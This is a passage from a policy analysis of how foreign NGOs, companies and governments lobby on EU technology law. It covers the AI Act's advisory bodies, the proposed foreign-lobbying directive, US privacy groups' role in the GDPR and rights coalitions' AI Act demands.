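Every type of group wanted binding rules, though businesses wanted somewhat looser ones. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where businesses were less worried about AI and less keen on strict rules. There was weak evidence that technology firms worried less about AI than other firms did, and no statistically significant difference in how strict the two wanted the rules to be.

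The study's main limitation on the question of foreign influence is that it left out the 119 organisations outside the EU, about 19 per cent of the 624 identified organisations that replied. The true share was higher, because the 505 organisations it kept include some multinationals that gave an EU address, such as the Japanese firm Fujitsu, which listed Belgium.

Tallberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 119 non-EU organisations included. The results were very similar, and businesses outside the EU also differed from other organisations there. This supports the split between business and everyone else, but it gives little evidence on whether foreign NGOs wanted something different from European ones. If the non-EU organisations had scored half a point higher on average than the EU ones, adding them would have raised the overall average by only about 0.1 (0.19 × 0.5). European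 NGOs had already scored close to the maximum, so an American group could hardly appear more demanding. And because the Commission wrote the questions, the scores don't reflect demands it didn't ask about. For example, the twelve items did not include duties for general-purpose models, which Gebru and colleagues sought in 2023.

### Meetings with lawmakers and governments

A group that wants a particular clause in the law has to do more than answer a questionnaire. It needs a member of the European Parliament to propose the clause as an amendment, and then negotiators to defend it in the trilogue, which outsiders can't attend.

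A group from outside the EU must join the EU's Transparency Register before it can meet EU decision-makers. Registration is formally voluntary, but since a 2021 agreement the EU institutions have required it for certain kinds of lobbying, including these meetings, as Dialer (2026) explains in *Regulation of 'Foreign' Lobbying in the EU*. Organisations declare their policy interests, lobbying costs and responsible staff, and accept a code of conduct. The register is open to lobbyists from any country, except for Russian companies, which the EU institutions agreed to remove. It had around 17,100 entries in March 2026.

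Korkea-aho describes the Commission and the Parliament as the main targets for lobbyists from outside the EU. The Council attracts them less because its ministers speak for their own countries, and an outsider has no member state to represent it. This was one reason American firms set up their own offices in Brussels early on. Others hire consultants. A survey from the early 2000s that Korkea-aho cites found that 71 per cent of commercial consultants in the EU worked for non-European or global clients. The Irish Times' *Why foreign governments are paying lobbyists to make their case in Brussels* (2026) reports that more governments are also using consultants instead of diplomats.

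Advocacy groups with national branches or members can reach governments more easily through them. Amnesty can ask its German or French organisation to lobby a minister, and EDRi's members lobby their own governments. FLI has no such network of national members, but its entry in the German parliament's lobby register suggests that it went to a large member state directly.

Companies spend far more than non-profits on this channel. Dialer cites an estimate by LobbyControl, a German watchdog group, that corporate lobbyists spent about €1.3 billion on influencing EU decisions in 2023. FLI's worldwide budget in 2025, including the grants it gave to others, was about 3 per cent of that. The corporate figure covers every industry, so it exaggerates the imbalance on AI. But FLI is one of the richest non-profits in the field, and its budget also pays for work outside the EU.

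### After the law passes

Lobbying continues after a law is passed. Korkea-aho's account covers the committees that help the Commission write implementing rules, the agencies that issue guidance, and the courts. Many of the examples concern REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law. Ten non-EU governments, including those of the US, China, Japan and Mexico, took an interest while the EU was drafting it. After it took effect, the debate shifted to how to interpret its wording.

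One dispute was over the word "article". Manufacturers and importers had duties when a hazardous substance made up more than 0.1 per cent of an article's weight, but the law did not make clear whether a product made of several parts was one article or many. For example, a 15-kilogram bicycle might have 5 grams of such a substance in its 100-gram pair of handlebar grips. The substance is 5 per cent of the grips but only 0.03 per cent of the bicycle, so the duties apply only if the grips count as an article. APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, sought answers on the notification duty in 2012. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in 2015 by ruling that the parts count as separate articles.

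The AI Act leaves similar questions open, such as how much a company must change someone else's model before the law treats the company as its provider. The Commission's guidelines address many of these questions. Foreign groups also took part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

Foreign groups find technical standards harder to influence. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will spell out the duties for high-risk AI systems. Experts normally join the committee through their own country's standards body. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national bodies of EU states and some neighbours, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, so ARTICLE 19 or Amnesty can still apply through the British Standards Institution despite Brexit. An American group needs a European branch or partner, or it can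 work on an international standard and hope that Europe adopts it. The EU also supports a handful of European organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, but they cannot vote.

Standards work takes years, and participants pay for their own time and travel. Companies usually supply most of the experts because a company with a product to sell can spare an engineer, while few advocacy groups employ one. Tallberg's earlier work on NGOs that trade information for access implied that foreign groups with technical staff should do well in low-profile settings like these. But experts join standards committees through national bodies, which puts foreign groups at a disadvantage unless they have a base in Europe.

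### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The AI Act set up two bodies to advise on how it is applied. Neither can change the law, but both give their members regular contact with the officials who enforce it.

The Advisory Forum advises the European Commission and the AI Board, where national governments are represented. In June 2026, after months of delay, the Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. The Act calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests but has no rule on members' nationality or where they are based, which leaves the choice to the Commission. Members serve for two years, renewable once, and the Commission expects them to attend plenary meetings, join working groups and write opinions on request. Membership has no obvious benefit for a small group that cannot spare anyone for this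 work. The three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, have permanent places, as do the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The AI Office may also invite observers, which could include foreign groups that are not members.

In November the members elected a co-chair from CDT Europe. The result suggests how useful a Brussels branch can be to a parent organization in Washington, although CDT Europe's own record on the Act may have mattered more to voters.

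The Scientific Panel is smaller and more technical. The Commission recruited its 60 experts as individuals for renewable 24-month terms, and most work at universities. They can alert the AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models, and they advise it on how to classify and test such models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on AI models escaping human control, on whether people can still monitor models, and on AI that improves itself.

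The selection rules for the panel allow at most three nationals of any one country. The list that the European Commission publishes contains 47 EU nationals, with at least one from each of the 27 member states, and 13 others:

- two each from Britain, Canada and the United States
- one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine

An expert's nationality is a poor guide to where they work. Marius Hobbhahn, who holds one of the panel's German places, co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. Adam Gleave, listed as British, co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California. Both sit in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest. But a seat still gives an expert from a foreign organisation a chance to explain its methods to the regulator without the organisation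 having to apply as a lobbyist. Rights groups have gained less from the panel because it recruits for skills such as model evaluation and cybersecurity.

### Should outsiders have a say?

Groups from inside and outside the EU can offer arguments about its AI rules, but elected politicians decide. The usual objection to foreign groups is that they have no mandate. Unlike Members of the European Parliament, an institute in California answers to its board and donors rather than to voters. That objection alone would also exclude EDRi and the German industry federations, which nobody elected either.

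A stronger version of the objection is that outside groups may not bear the consequences of a bad rule. Suppose an American group persuades the EU to require expensive tests, and a developer responds by keeping its model out of Europe. Europeans lose access to the model, while the group's supporters at home can still use it. Lawmakers therefore have reason to discount the group's judgement about whether a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but not its evidence about how a model fails, because they can ask other experts to check that.

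If the EU shut out only foreign NGOs, foreign companies could still lobby it. Tallberg and colleagues note that tech businesses called for regulation in public while lobbying the EU for a lighter burden, citing a press report about OpenAI. When the EU was preparing REACH, the Bush administration worked against it alongside the American chemical industry, according to a report for the US congressman Henry Waxman that Korkea-aho cites. More recently, Transparency International's EU office accused the Commission of deferring to American and selected business interests when it cut back sustainability rules (Giufrè 2026, *New TI EU report reveals EU courted US and select business interests*). Banning foreign companies as well as NGOs would be fair in a narrow sense, but it would deprive the EU of information about products that are mostly American.

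Foreign pressure on a law can backfire. One scholar cited by Korkea-aho suggested that opposition from abroad helped Europeans stick to REACH because it let the EU defend its authority as a global regulator. American groups that support EU rules may benefit from the same reaction when their own government attacks those rules.

The other main reply is that EU rules affect people abroad. Under what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, people whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. The AI Act plainly affects foreign companies, because it binds them directly. Whether it affects an American job applicant depends on whether companies apply the rules in the United States or legislators copy them there. If neither happens, the principle gives American groups only a weak claim to be heard in Brussels, even if they hope the rules will spread. Workers in Kenya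 who label training data for models sold in Europe have a more direct stake, since a duty to document how developers collect and prepare data could affect their jobs.

Those workers are also among the least likely to be heard, as we would expect from Rasmussen and Alexandrova's finding that trade and wealth raise participation. The Scientific Panel has one African member, from Egypt, and nobody listed under a country in Latin America, South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. So the people claiming that foreign groups speak for those outside Europe are mostly North American and British. Some groups, such as Access Now, which has offices in Tunisia and Costa Rica, have better grounds for the claim than others.

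Funding adds to the problem. FLI depends heavily on one donor. The MacArthur Foundation supports both EDRi and CDT's parent organisation, so a lawmaker who hears the same view from EDRi and CDT Europe is hearing from two groups with a common funder. The foundation didn't necessarily dictate that view, and EDRi's members vote on its affairs. But foundations decide which issues get full-time staff, and if the Chicago-based MacArthur Foundation changed its priorities, a Brussels campaign could end while European supporters still wanted it.

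Public money is the obvious alternative, but it is also disputed. In November 2026 a European Parliament working group on the financing of NGOs adopted its final report. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, which had initiated the inquiry, welcomed the report under the headline *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers’ expense* (EPP Group, 2026). The Good Lobby, a Brussels organisation that trains civil society advocates, objected in Giufrè's *Last week, the EPP did it again* (2026) that the party had sided with the far right on NGOs. If the EU cuts its grants to European groups, those groups will depend more on private foundations, many of them American, which would increase the foreign influence that some politicians dislike.

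The case for hearing foreign groups is strongest where access is unlimited, as in consultations, where one more reply doesn't displace anyone else's and officials can ignore it. Seats on the Advisory Forum are limited, so one given to an American group is unavailable to a Polish or Portuguese one. It seems reasonable for the Commission to prefer groups with European members for these seats, and to make an exception when a foreign group knows something that no European applicant does. In both settings, lawmakers need to know who is paying these groups, and the stated purpose of a proposed EU law is to tell them.

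### The directive on lobbying for foreign governments

The directive, which the Commission proposed on 12 December 2023, would require people and organisations that lobby in the EU on behalf of a non-EU government to enter a public register. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 27 November 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions (Marchal, 2025, *European Parliament adopts its position on transparency of interest representation*). National governments agreed theirs on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Transparency of interest representation*). As of December 2026 the directive is not binding, because the Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate a common text, which each country must then write into its own law.

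Critics of the Commission's proposal fear a "foreign agent" law. Russia's version requires groups with foreign support to register under a label that suggests treason, and the authorities have used it to shut many of them down. Hungary passed a milder law in 2017 that made NGOs declare foreign donations and call themselves foreign-supported, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that it broke EU law. When the Commission first sought views on its own plan in February 2023, the reaction was so hostile that it postponed the proposal and carried out an impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Defence of Democracy Dilemma* (2025) recounts that the UN's human rights chief also wrote to the Commission's president with concerns.

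Unlike the Russian law, the proposal covers groups based on who they lobby for. The Delors Centre explains that a group with foreign funding is not covered if the money has no link to a foreign government. That would exempt most of the AI groups described so far. ARTICLE 19 is a less clear case because the US State Department is among its donors. The Parliament's version would help it by not counting grants unrelated to lobbying as payment. The Brussels Times reports that this version also forbids penalties based on registration alone and provides that registration should not attract a negative label.

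The Commission estimated that the EU has about 3.56 million providers of interest representation, and that 98 per cent of them are civil society organisations. Any of these organisations that receives money from abroad, even one outside the scope, would have to make sure that no foreign government was behind the money, or risk a sanction.

The Commission's draft would have stopped national governments from adding their own requirements. The Delors Centre regarded this as a safeguard, though a fragile one where the rule of law is weak. The Council instead prefers minimum harmonisation, which would let governments keep or introduce extra measures on certain conditions. The Council also removed the upper limits on penalties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). To prevent stigma, it requires that extra national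 measures not arbitrarily restrict particular organisations. But a government that wanted to harass NGOs would be the first to judge whether its own measures were arbitrary, and a group might wait years for a court to disagree.

Civil Society Europe, an umbrella body for NGOs, had already called the risk of misuse large when the Parliament adopted its milder text. Power (2025), writing for the group in *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation*, welcomed the exclusion of grants and the limit to administrative fines, but asked the EU either to withdraw the directive or to cover all paid lobbying, wherever the money comes from. The second option has considerable merit because it would give lawmakers the same information about an American foundation, a Chinese ministry and a German carmaker, and would be hard to use against foreigners. The Parliament's Socialists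 had suggested something similar, but the centre-right and liberal groups considered it unfeasible.

The directive could also have an unintended Brussels Effect. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey, some of which have already used transparency rules against NGOs, could present the directive as European approval for foreign agent laws.

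### American visa bans

Pressure on people who work across borders also comes from Washington. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five people from entering the country. According to Bahgat (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*, they were:

- Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner for the internal market
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse
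- Imran Ahmed, a Briton who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States
- Clare Melford, who helped to found the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites

The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship* (2025) records that the ban used a provision of immigration law on people whose entry could seriously harm US foreign policy. The stated grievance was the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act. But Breton was also the commissioner in charge when the EU proposed the AI Act, and many digital rights groups work on both laws. An advocate with family or funders in the United States may reasonably wonder whether campaigning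 for strict AI rules could get them denied a visa.

Ahmed had the most to lose, because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident with a wife and child who are US citizens. A judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In July 2026 another federal judge blocked the wider policy of deporting or denying visas to foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech. But on 8 September a judge in New York dismissed Ahmed's own case (Singh and Raymond 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She said a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear his claims, though they might well be valid. She kept the protection against his detention in place for five more working days so he could appeal.

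## What did US privacy groups achieve when the EU wrote the GDPR?

American privacy and consumer groups used several of these channels while the EU was writing the GDPR. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to the European Parliament, testified there, sent a delegation to Brussels and asked their own government to stop lobbying against the law. In March 2014 the Parliament voted overwhelmingly for a strong version of it. This is the best-documented American campaign on EU technology law before the AI Act, which makes it the obvious precedent for lobbying on that act. The record suggests that the groups had much less effect on the GDPR than Edward Snowden's leak of US intelligence documents did.

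### The campaign before Snowden

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Under its draft, companies that relied on people's consent to use their data would need that consent to be explicit, and national data protection authorities could fine a company up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The US government had already begun to object by December 2011, when the Department of Commerce argued in an informal note that the plan could harm the "global interoperability" of privacy rules. EDRi obtained the note and answered it, according to EPIC's *US Lobbying Against New European Privacy Law* (2011).

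In September 2012, more than twenty US groups, including Consumers Union and Public Citizen, wrote to members of the European Parliament in support of the proposal (EPIC, *U.S. Consumer Groups Endorse Proposed European Privacy Law*, 2012). Their stated reason was that the law "will benefit consumers around the globe" as businesses improved their privacy practices and security (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Applauds European Union for Proposing Stronger Privacy Rights*, 2012). This would be true only if companies applied EU rules to customers outside the EU, which nobody could check in 2012.

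The groups also hoped US policymakers would learn from the EU. President Obama had proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights, but it had no legal force. Most of what the groups praised was already in the Commission's draft: a broader definition of personal information, a right to limit profiling, a duty to report data breaches, and stronger regulators. They suggested several ways to tighten the text.

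On 21 January 2013, a delegation from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Digital Democracy and Friends of Privacy USA met EU officials in Brussels. *Privacy groups lobby EU to crack down on Web companies* (Sasso, 2013) reported that the delegation aimed to counter the US government's lobbying. The Center for Digital Democracy's *US Consumer and Civil Liberties Groups Tell EU Policymakers* argued that weaker rights in Europe would threaten internet users everywhere.

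Within about two weeks of the delegation's return, 18 groups wrote to the Attorney General, the Secretary of State and other senior officials to ask for a meeting. According to EPIC's *US NGOs Urge US Government To Support EU Privacy Proposals*, every member of the European Parliament they had met described "an unprecedented lobbying campaign" by US agencies and businesses. The groups wrote that the United States "should not stand in the way" of Europe's reform, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Privacy groups request meeting with U.S. officials*. This reversed the boomerang pattern, since the groups were asking their own government not to interfere with lawmaking abroad.

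Neither effort visibly slowed the lobbying. By May 2013 the Parliament's civil liberties committee had received more than 3,000 amendments. Lobbyplag, a project by Austrian privacy activists, rated 1,263 of them as weakening privacy, 943 as strengthening it and 953 as neutral, according to *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019), a doctoral study that compared successive drafts of the law with lobbyists' requests. Some members had copied lobbyists' wording into their amendments. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who was steering the law through the Parliament, warned on 29 May that lawmakers were only watering down existing law. On 6 June the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, whose original proposal was meant to raise standards, said she would accept nothing weaker than the EU's 1995 rules.

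### Snowden and the Parliament's vote

The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published secret documents on PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked them.

Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, measured the leaks' effect on public attention by counting articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries between January 2012 and March 2014. Coverage tripled after the leaks. Companies that had lobbied alongside the US government had to distance themselves from it. Albrecht and Reding presented the law as Europe's answer to American spying, and members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) called for a clause against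 foreign surveillance. One of them, Marielle Gallo, had earlier proposed an amendment on pseudonymous data that was identical to one from the American Chamber of Commerce.

In mid-October, 23 US groups wrote to the Parliament again. They pointed out that Congress had failed to update privacy law or restrain the NSA, and that US internet firms were more involved with the agency than the groups had known. Until Congress acted, they wrote, the EU "offers the best prospect for the protection of Internet users around the globe". *23 US Public Interest Groups Back European Union Data Protection Regulation* (Consumer Watchdog, 2013) lists the ACLU, EPIC, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America among the signatories. The last three also signed the April 2026 letter that asked the EU to stand by its digital laws.

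The civil liberties committee approved its text by 48 votes to one within about a week of that letter. (Rossi dates the vote to November, but the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed it on 22 October.) The full Parliament followed in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour. Albrecht told *Time* that he hadn't expected the committee to accept his stronger amendments in only two hours.

The October letter came too late to have shaped much of that text, because the committee had been negotiating it for months. At most, it could have reassured members who had already decided.

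### How attention turned money into a handicap

The salience argument explains the reversal. When few people follow a law, legislators rely on companies for expertise and see little electoral risk in it. When many people follow it, legislators worry about appearing to be under companies' influence. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, add that public attention hurts foreign companies more than domestic ones. A multinational's expertise, money and connections help it when few people are watching but count against it when many are, because voters dislike foreign corporations writing their laws even more than they dislike domestic ones doing so. Civil society groups can point to that influence to discredit the companies' position, which gives consumers' demands more weight.

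The paradox in the title is that a European firm gains a powerful partner when it joins forces with Google or Facebook, but shares their bad reputation once the public is watching. Kalyanpur and Newman's popular summary, *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, describes how Albrecht condemned foreign firms' influence and how European companies came to look like tools of American ones.

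To test this, the two political scientists used leaked position papers from business groups, which showed what companies had asked for in private. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* (Newman, 2016), a conference paper on the same project, compares these demands with five key components of the law. The results strongly supported the hypotheses, including the prediction that American firms have the least influence on high-salience policy.

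A strength of the study's design is that nobody in Brussels chose the date of the leaks, so the change in attention came from outside the negotiation. Its weakness is that the leaks both drew public attention to privacy and linked American technology companies to American spying. A privacy scandal at a European bank would have drawn attention without linking Google to spying, and the GDPR case can't show whether Google's lobbying would have become less effective then too. The study also covers only one law, so it can't show how often such scandals occur.

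It is more informative about civil society in general than about American groups, which were also foreign. The American groups seem to have avoided the disadvantage of being foreign because they were arguing against their own government and their own country's companies, so nobody could mistake them for agents of either. A foreign group whose demands suited companies from its home country would have less protection from that suspicion.

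### Business did not speak with one voice

Businesses were more divided over the GDPR than Rossi's account of privacy advocates against Silicon Valley suggests. Atikcan and Chalmers (2018), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, compiled data on who lobbied and on which side, and found that economic sector mattered most in determining a firm's side. Finance and retail firms faced costs that others did not, and had reason to oppose the GDPR. A larger and more varied group of firms, with more lobbying power, was on the other side.

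Hildén's evidence fits part of this. Members of the European Parliament copied text from eight business lobbies, five of them from finance, credit data or retail, including eBay and Amazon. A company could also support the law and still fight particular clauses. Multinationals wanted one set of rules to replace differing national ones, and telecoms companies strongly supported extending the law to firms outside the EU because they competed with American internet companies. The US groups' argument depended most on this extension, but it had powerful commercial backers, and the Commission had put it in the draft before the groups wrote their first letter.

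Timing mattered for companies too. *Shifting Battlegrounds* applied a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in large sets of texts, to every lobbying document from two consultations on the GDPR. Firms first tried to influence what the law would cover, and later turned to the specific interests of other parties. Hildén concludes that taking part early matters more for campaigners than for large firms, which can still reach national governments near the end of the process. The US groups' best-known letters came after the Commission had made its main choices.

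### What survived in the final law

After the Parliament voted in 2014, national governments agreed their own version in June 2015. The two sides then negotiated the final text, which the EU adopted in April 2016. Rossi's account ends with the Parliament. Hildén followed the drafts to the end and concluded that privacy groups fared less well, because the final law was closer to the governments' version, which suited business better.

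| Issue | Parliament's text, 2014 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Always explicit | Explicit for sensitive data, otherwise "unambiguous" |
| Maximum fine | 5% of turnover | 4% of turnover |
| Handing data to foreign authorities | Needs a treaty | Largely kept, as Article 48 |
| Lighter duties when the risk is low | Largely absent | Included, as business groups had asked |
| Complaints by NGOs without a named person's mandate | Allowed | Only where national law allows them |
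| Pseudonymous data as a separate category | Included, as business groups had asked | Dropped |

The table shows that both sides had losses and that the Parliament's text was never purely what privacy campaigners wanted. Even after the Snowden revelations, its members kept a category of pseudonymous data that technology companies had promoted.

Hildén's explanation is that public attention moved the Parliament but hardly moved the Council, whose ministers negotiate in private and listen to companies at home. This narrows the salience argument to the claim that attention helps campaigners in the institution that voters can see, and only while the attention lasts. Attention may have had some effect on the Council too, since Angela Merkel publicly backed the law after the Snowden leaks and the rules on sending data abroad became stricter. The stronger Parliament text probably also gave its negotiators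 more to concede, so the final law could have been even weaker without the leaks.

### Would the law have differed without the American groups?

Explanations other than the American groups' lobbying are strong. Hildén found that the Commission's draft of January 2012 already leaned towards privacy advocates, although business had dominated the earlier consultations. Albrecht had already drafted strict amendments by the time the American delegation arrived. Janciute's doctoral thesis attributes the outcome mainly to the EU institutions, above all the Parliament's own political will, and treats the Snowden leaks as an outside event to which the institutions reacted. A network analysis of 103 actors by Laurer and Seidl, summarised by Hildén, found that the coalition for the GDPR was smaller and looser than its opponents before the leaks began in June 2013, and stronger and denser afterwards.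 This timing suggests that the leaks strengthened the coalition, since the American groups had sent their first letter nine months earlier.

Copied text gives a more direct test of influence. Green and Pirate members took wording from EDRi, a European group, and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch one. The only American wording found came from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, and Hildén's list of successful lobbyists contains no US privacy group. The search covered only leaked documents and couldn't detect influence through conversation. Still, a group that had supplied important clauses would probably have left some trace, as EDRi did.

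The groups could offer some things that Europeans could not, and these are where their influence is most likely to lie:

- **Rebutting the US government.** Only Americans could tell a European lawmaker that American consumers disagreed with the American ambassador. But EDRi had answered another US lobbying paper in *US lobbying against the data protection reform intensifies* (2013) four days before the delegation's meetings. Reding had also written to the ambassador, William Kennard, in December 2012 to correct his claim that companies would always need explicit consent, when consent was only one of six legal grounds for using data.
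- **Official documents.** Access Now used American freedom of information law in February 2013 to ask three US departments about their lobbying, and filed a parallel request with the Commission. As Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* recounts, the Department of Commerce released 26 heavily redacted documents of little use, and the other two had not replied. The revealing document, Reding's letter to Kennard, came from the Commission.
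- **Evidence about US companies.** The Center for Digital Democracy could explain how American marketers built profiles of people from their browsing, purchases and location. Snowden's documents covered a related subject with far greater force, and no organisation's campaign produced them.
- **Cover against a charge of protectionism.** Support from 23 American organisations made it harder to dismiss the law as an attack on American business. This may be the groups' most valuable contribution, but none of these studies measures it.

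On the remaining issues, such as breach notification, stronger regulators and limits on profiling, the US groups endorsed what the Commission had proposed and European campaigners were already defending. The law would probably have been much the same without their letters. The US groups may have gained more from the contact than the Europeans did, because they learned in Brussels what US officials were doing there and could raise it in Washington. EDRi's *US privacy groups believe US officials lobby to weaken EU privacy* (2013) also publicised their complaint in Europe.

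Their effort was also small and intermittent. *The Formation of Transnational Movements?* (Tarrow, 2017) draws on Colin Bennett's work to describe privacy advocates who moved from episode to episode and had formed no sustained transatlantic movement by the time of the leaks. Money wasn't the main obstacle for the American groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised about $7.9 million from individuals and foundations in its 2015 accounts, while London's Privacy International raised about £1.5 million in 2014–15. Yet the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not sign the October 2013 letter, and the groups that did had mostly domestic work to do. Campaigning from a lasting office in Brussels, as several AI groups now can, would be different, so the GDPR letters are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

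### Complaints after 2018

The GDPR also gave private groups a role in enforcing it. Under Article 80, a person can ask a non-profit to bring a complaint to a regulator on their behalf, and EU countries may let such groups complain on their own initiative. Jang and Newman (2022), in *Enforcing European Privacy Regulations from Below*, call these complaints "transnational fire alarms". Regulators can't inspect every company, so they depend on outsiders to report violations, and a complaint in one country can lead to an investigation of a company that operates across the EU.

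The Austrian activist Max Schrems had shown how to use American evidence in a European legal challenge under the older rules. Relying on Snowden's disclosures, he complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. The regulator refused to investigate, and the Irish High Court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2015 that court struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that had let companies move Europeans' data to the United States. The American evidence was very important, but the person who used it was a European with the right to sue.

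On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, Schrems's organisation noyb and other NGOs complained to four national regulators that companies were forcing users to consent. The French regulator investigated Google and fined it €50 million, which Hildén notes was about four hours of Google's revenue. The law allowed fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, or about 350 hours' worth, so the fine was roughly a hundredth of the maximum. The regulator also rejected the way Google obtained consent for tracking, which may have mattered more than the money.

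The extent of this varies by group and country. *The civic transformation of data privacy implementation in Europe*, a study of thirteen European NGOs, sorts them by whether they work nationally or across borders, and by whether they want to settle an individual grievance or change general practice. The GDPR's enforcement procedure is still in dispute. In February 2025, 32 groups, including EDRi, Access Now and noyb, complained that the EU was missing a chance to make it stable, according to MLex's *GDPR procedural reform negotiations criticized by civil society* (2025).

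Article 80 covers only non-profits set up under the law of an EU country, so to use it an American group needs a European entity, as Access Now has in Belgium, or a European partner willing to file.

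## Did rights coalitions win the bans and safeguards they wanted in the AI Act?

Unlike the American groups that occasionally wrote to Brussels about the GDPR, the rights groups that worked on the AI Act campaigned for more than three years, with staff in Brussels and a shared list of demands. They won some of the restrictions they wanted on companies, employers and schools, but national governments removed most of the restrictions on police forces, border agencies and intelligence services that the groups had gained in the Parliament.

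### The coalition and its foreign members

In July 2023, as the trilogues began, 150 organisations signed a statement of demands. Thirteen groups drafted it, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023). The drafters included EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and groups specialising in disability, criminal justice and undocumented migration. Sarah Chander of Equinox, a racial justice organisation, led the core group.

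Four of the thirteen drafters were foreign by seat or legal base: Access Now, Amnesty, the London criminal justice group Fair Trials and Electronic Frontier Norway. In April 2024 the coalition published a joint verdict on the finished law, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), and four of its eleven named contributors worked for Access Now, Amnesty or ARTICLE 19. Foreign groups made up a much smaller share of the wider movement. At least five of the 41 signatories to the open letter that EDRi published in April 2026 were foreign: Access Now, Amnesty, ARTICLE 19, the British charity Glitch and the Turkish association Alternatif Bilişim. You'd expect foreign groups to make up more of the drafters than of the signatories, since they can pay specialists.

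Access Now sat on the expert group that advised the Commission on AI before the law was drafted, where it criticised the reliance on voluntary ethics and argued for binding rules. In 2021, Fair Trials called for a ban on predictive policing, and it led the campaign for one with EDRi. On 29 November 2023, a week before the last trilogue, Amnesty International (2023) asked EU governments to accept a full ban on facial recognition in public and to drop exemptions for national security, migration control and policing.

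### Four demands

Four of the coalition's many demands show most clearly how the law changed as it passed through the EU institutions.

| Demand | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Best point reached | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Ban on police use, with three exceptions | Full ban (Parliament, June 2023) | Ban on police use, with much the same exceptions |
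| Ban predictive policing | No ban, but strict duties as a high-risk use | Ban on predictions from profiling, location or past offences (Parliament, June 2023) | Ban only on some predictions about individuals |
| Require fundamental rights impact assessments | None | Duty on users of high-risk systems, with affected groups consulted (Parliament, June 2023) | Duty mainly on public bodies, with no consultation |
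| Limit uses in migration and national security | Some migration uses high-risk | Ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities (Parliament, June 2023) | No such ban, and a general exemption for national security |

Live facial recognition compares the faces on a camera feed with a database as people walk past. The Commission proposed to ban police from using it in public except to look for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. The Parliament removed the exceptions. EIPA's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* predicted a dispute over this because governments wanted police to keep the technology, and the final Act restored the exceptions in slightly different words. The main change from the Commission's proposal is that police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, except in urgent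 cases.

The Act doesn't ban retrospective facial recognition, in which police run stored footage through the same software. In the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Daniel Leufer of Access Now explained that a live system can identify a person standing in a train station now, while a retrospective one can find that the same person went to the station, a bank and a supermarket yesterday. The coalition regarded the two as equally invasive. It also pointed out that one safeguard would let police search on suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than existing data protection law sets.

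Police can use the exceptions for live recognition only in countries that pass a national law allowing it, so the dispute has moved to national governments. Czech police switched off facial recognition cameras at Prague airport because of the Act, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. The Czech government then approved a plan to legalise the technology at international airports, which Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground* describes as an attempt to get round the Act.

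Predictive policing uses data to forecast who will commit a crime or where one will happen. The campaign against it was helped in February 2023, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down two states' laws on automated police data analysis. The Parliament's ban followed in June. The final ban covers predictions about individuals based on profiling or personality traits, and does not apply when a system supports a police officer's own assessment. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* notes that the ban does not cover systems that target areas, which police forces across Europe use widely. Leufer wrote that a version leaked during the final talks was too vague to ban any existing system.

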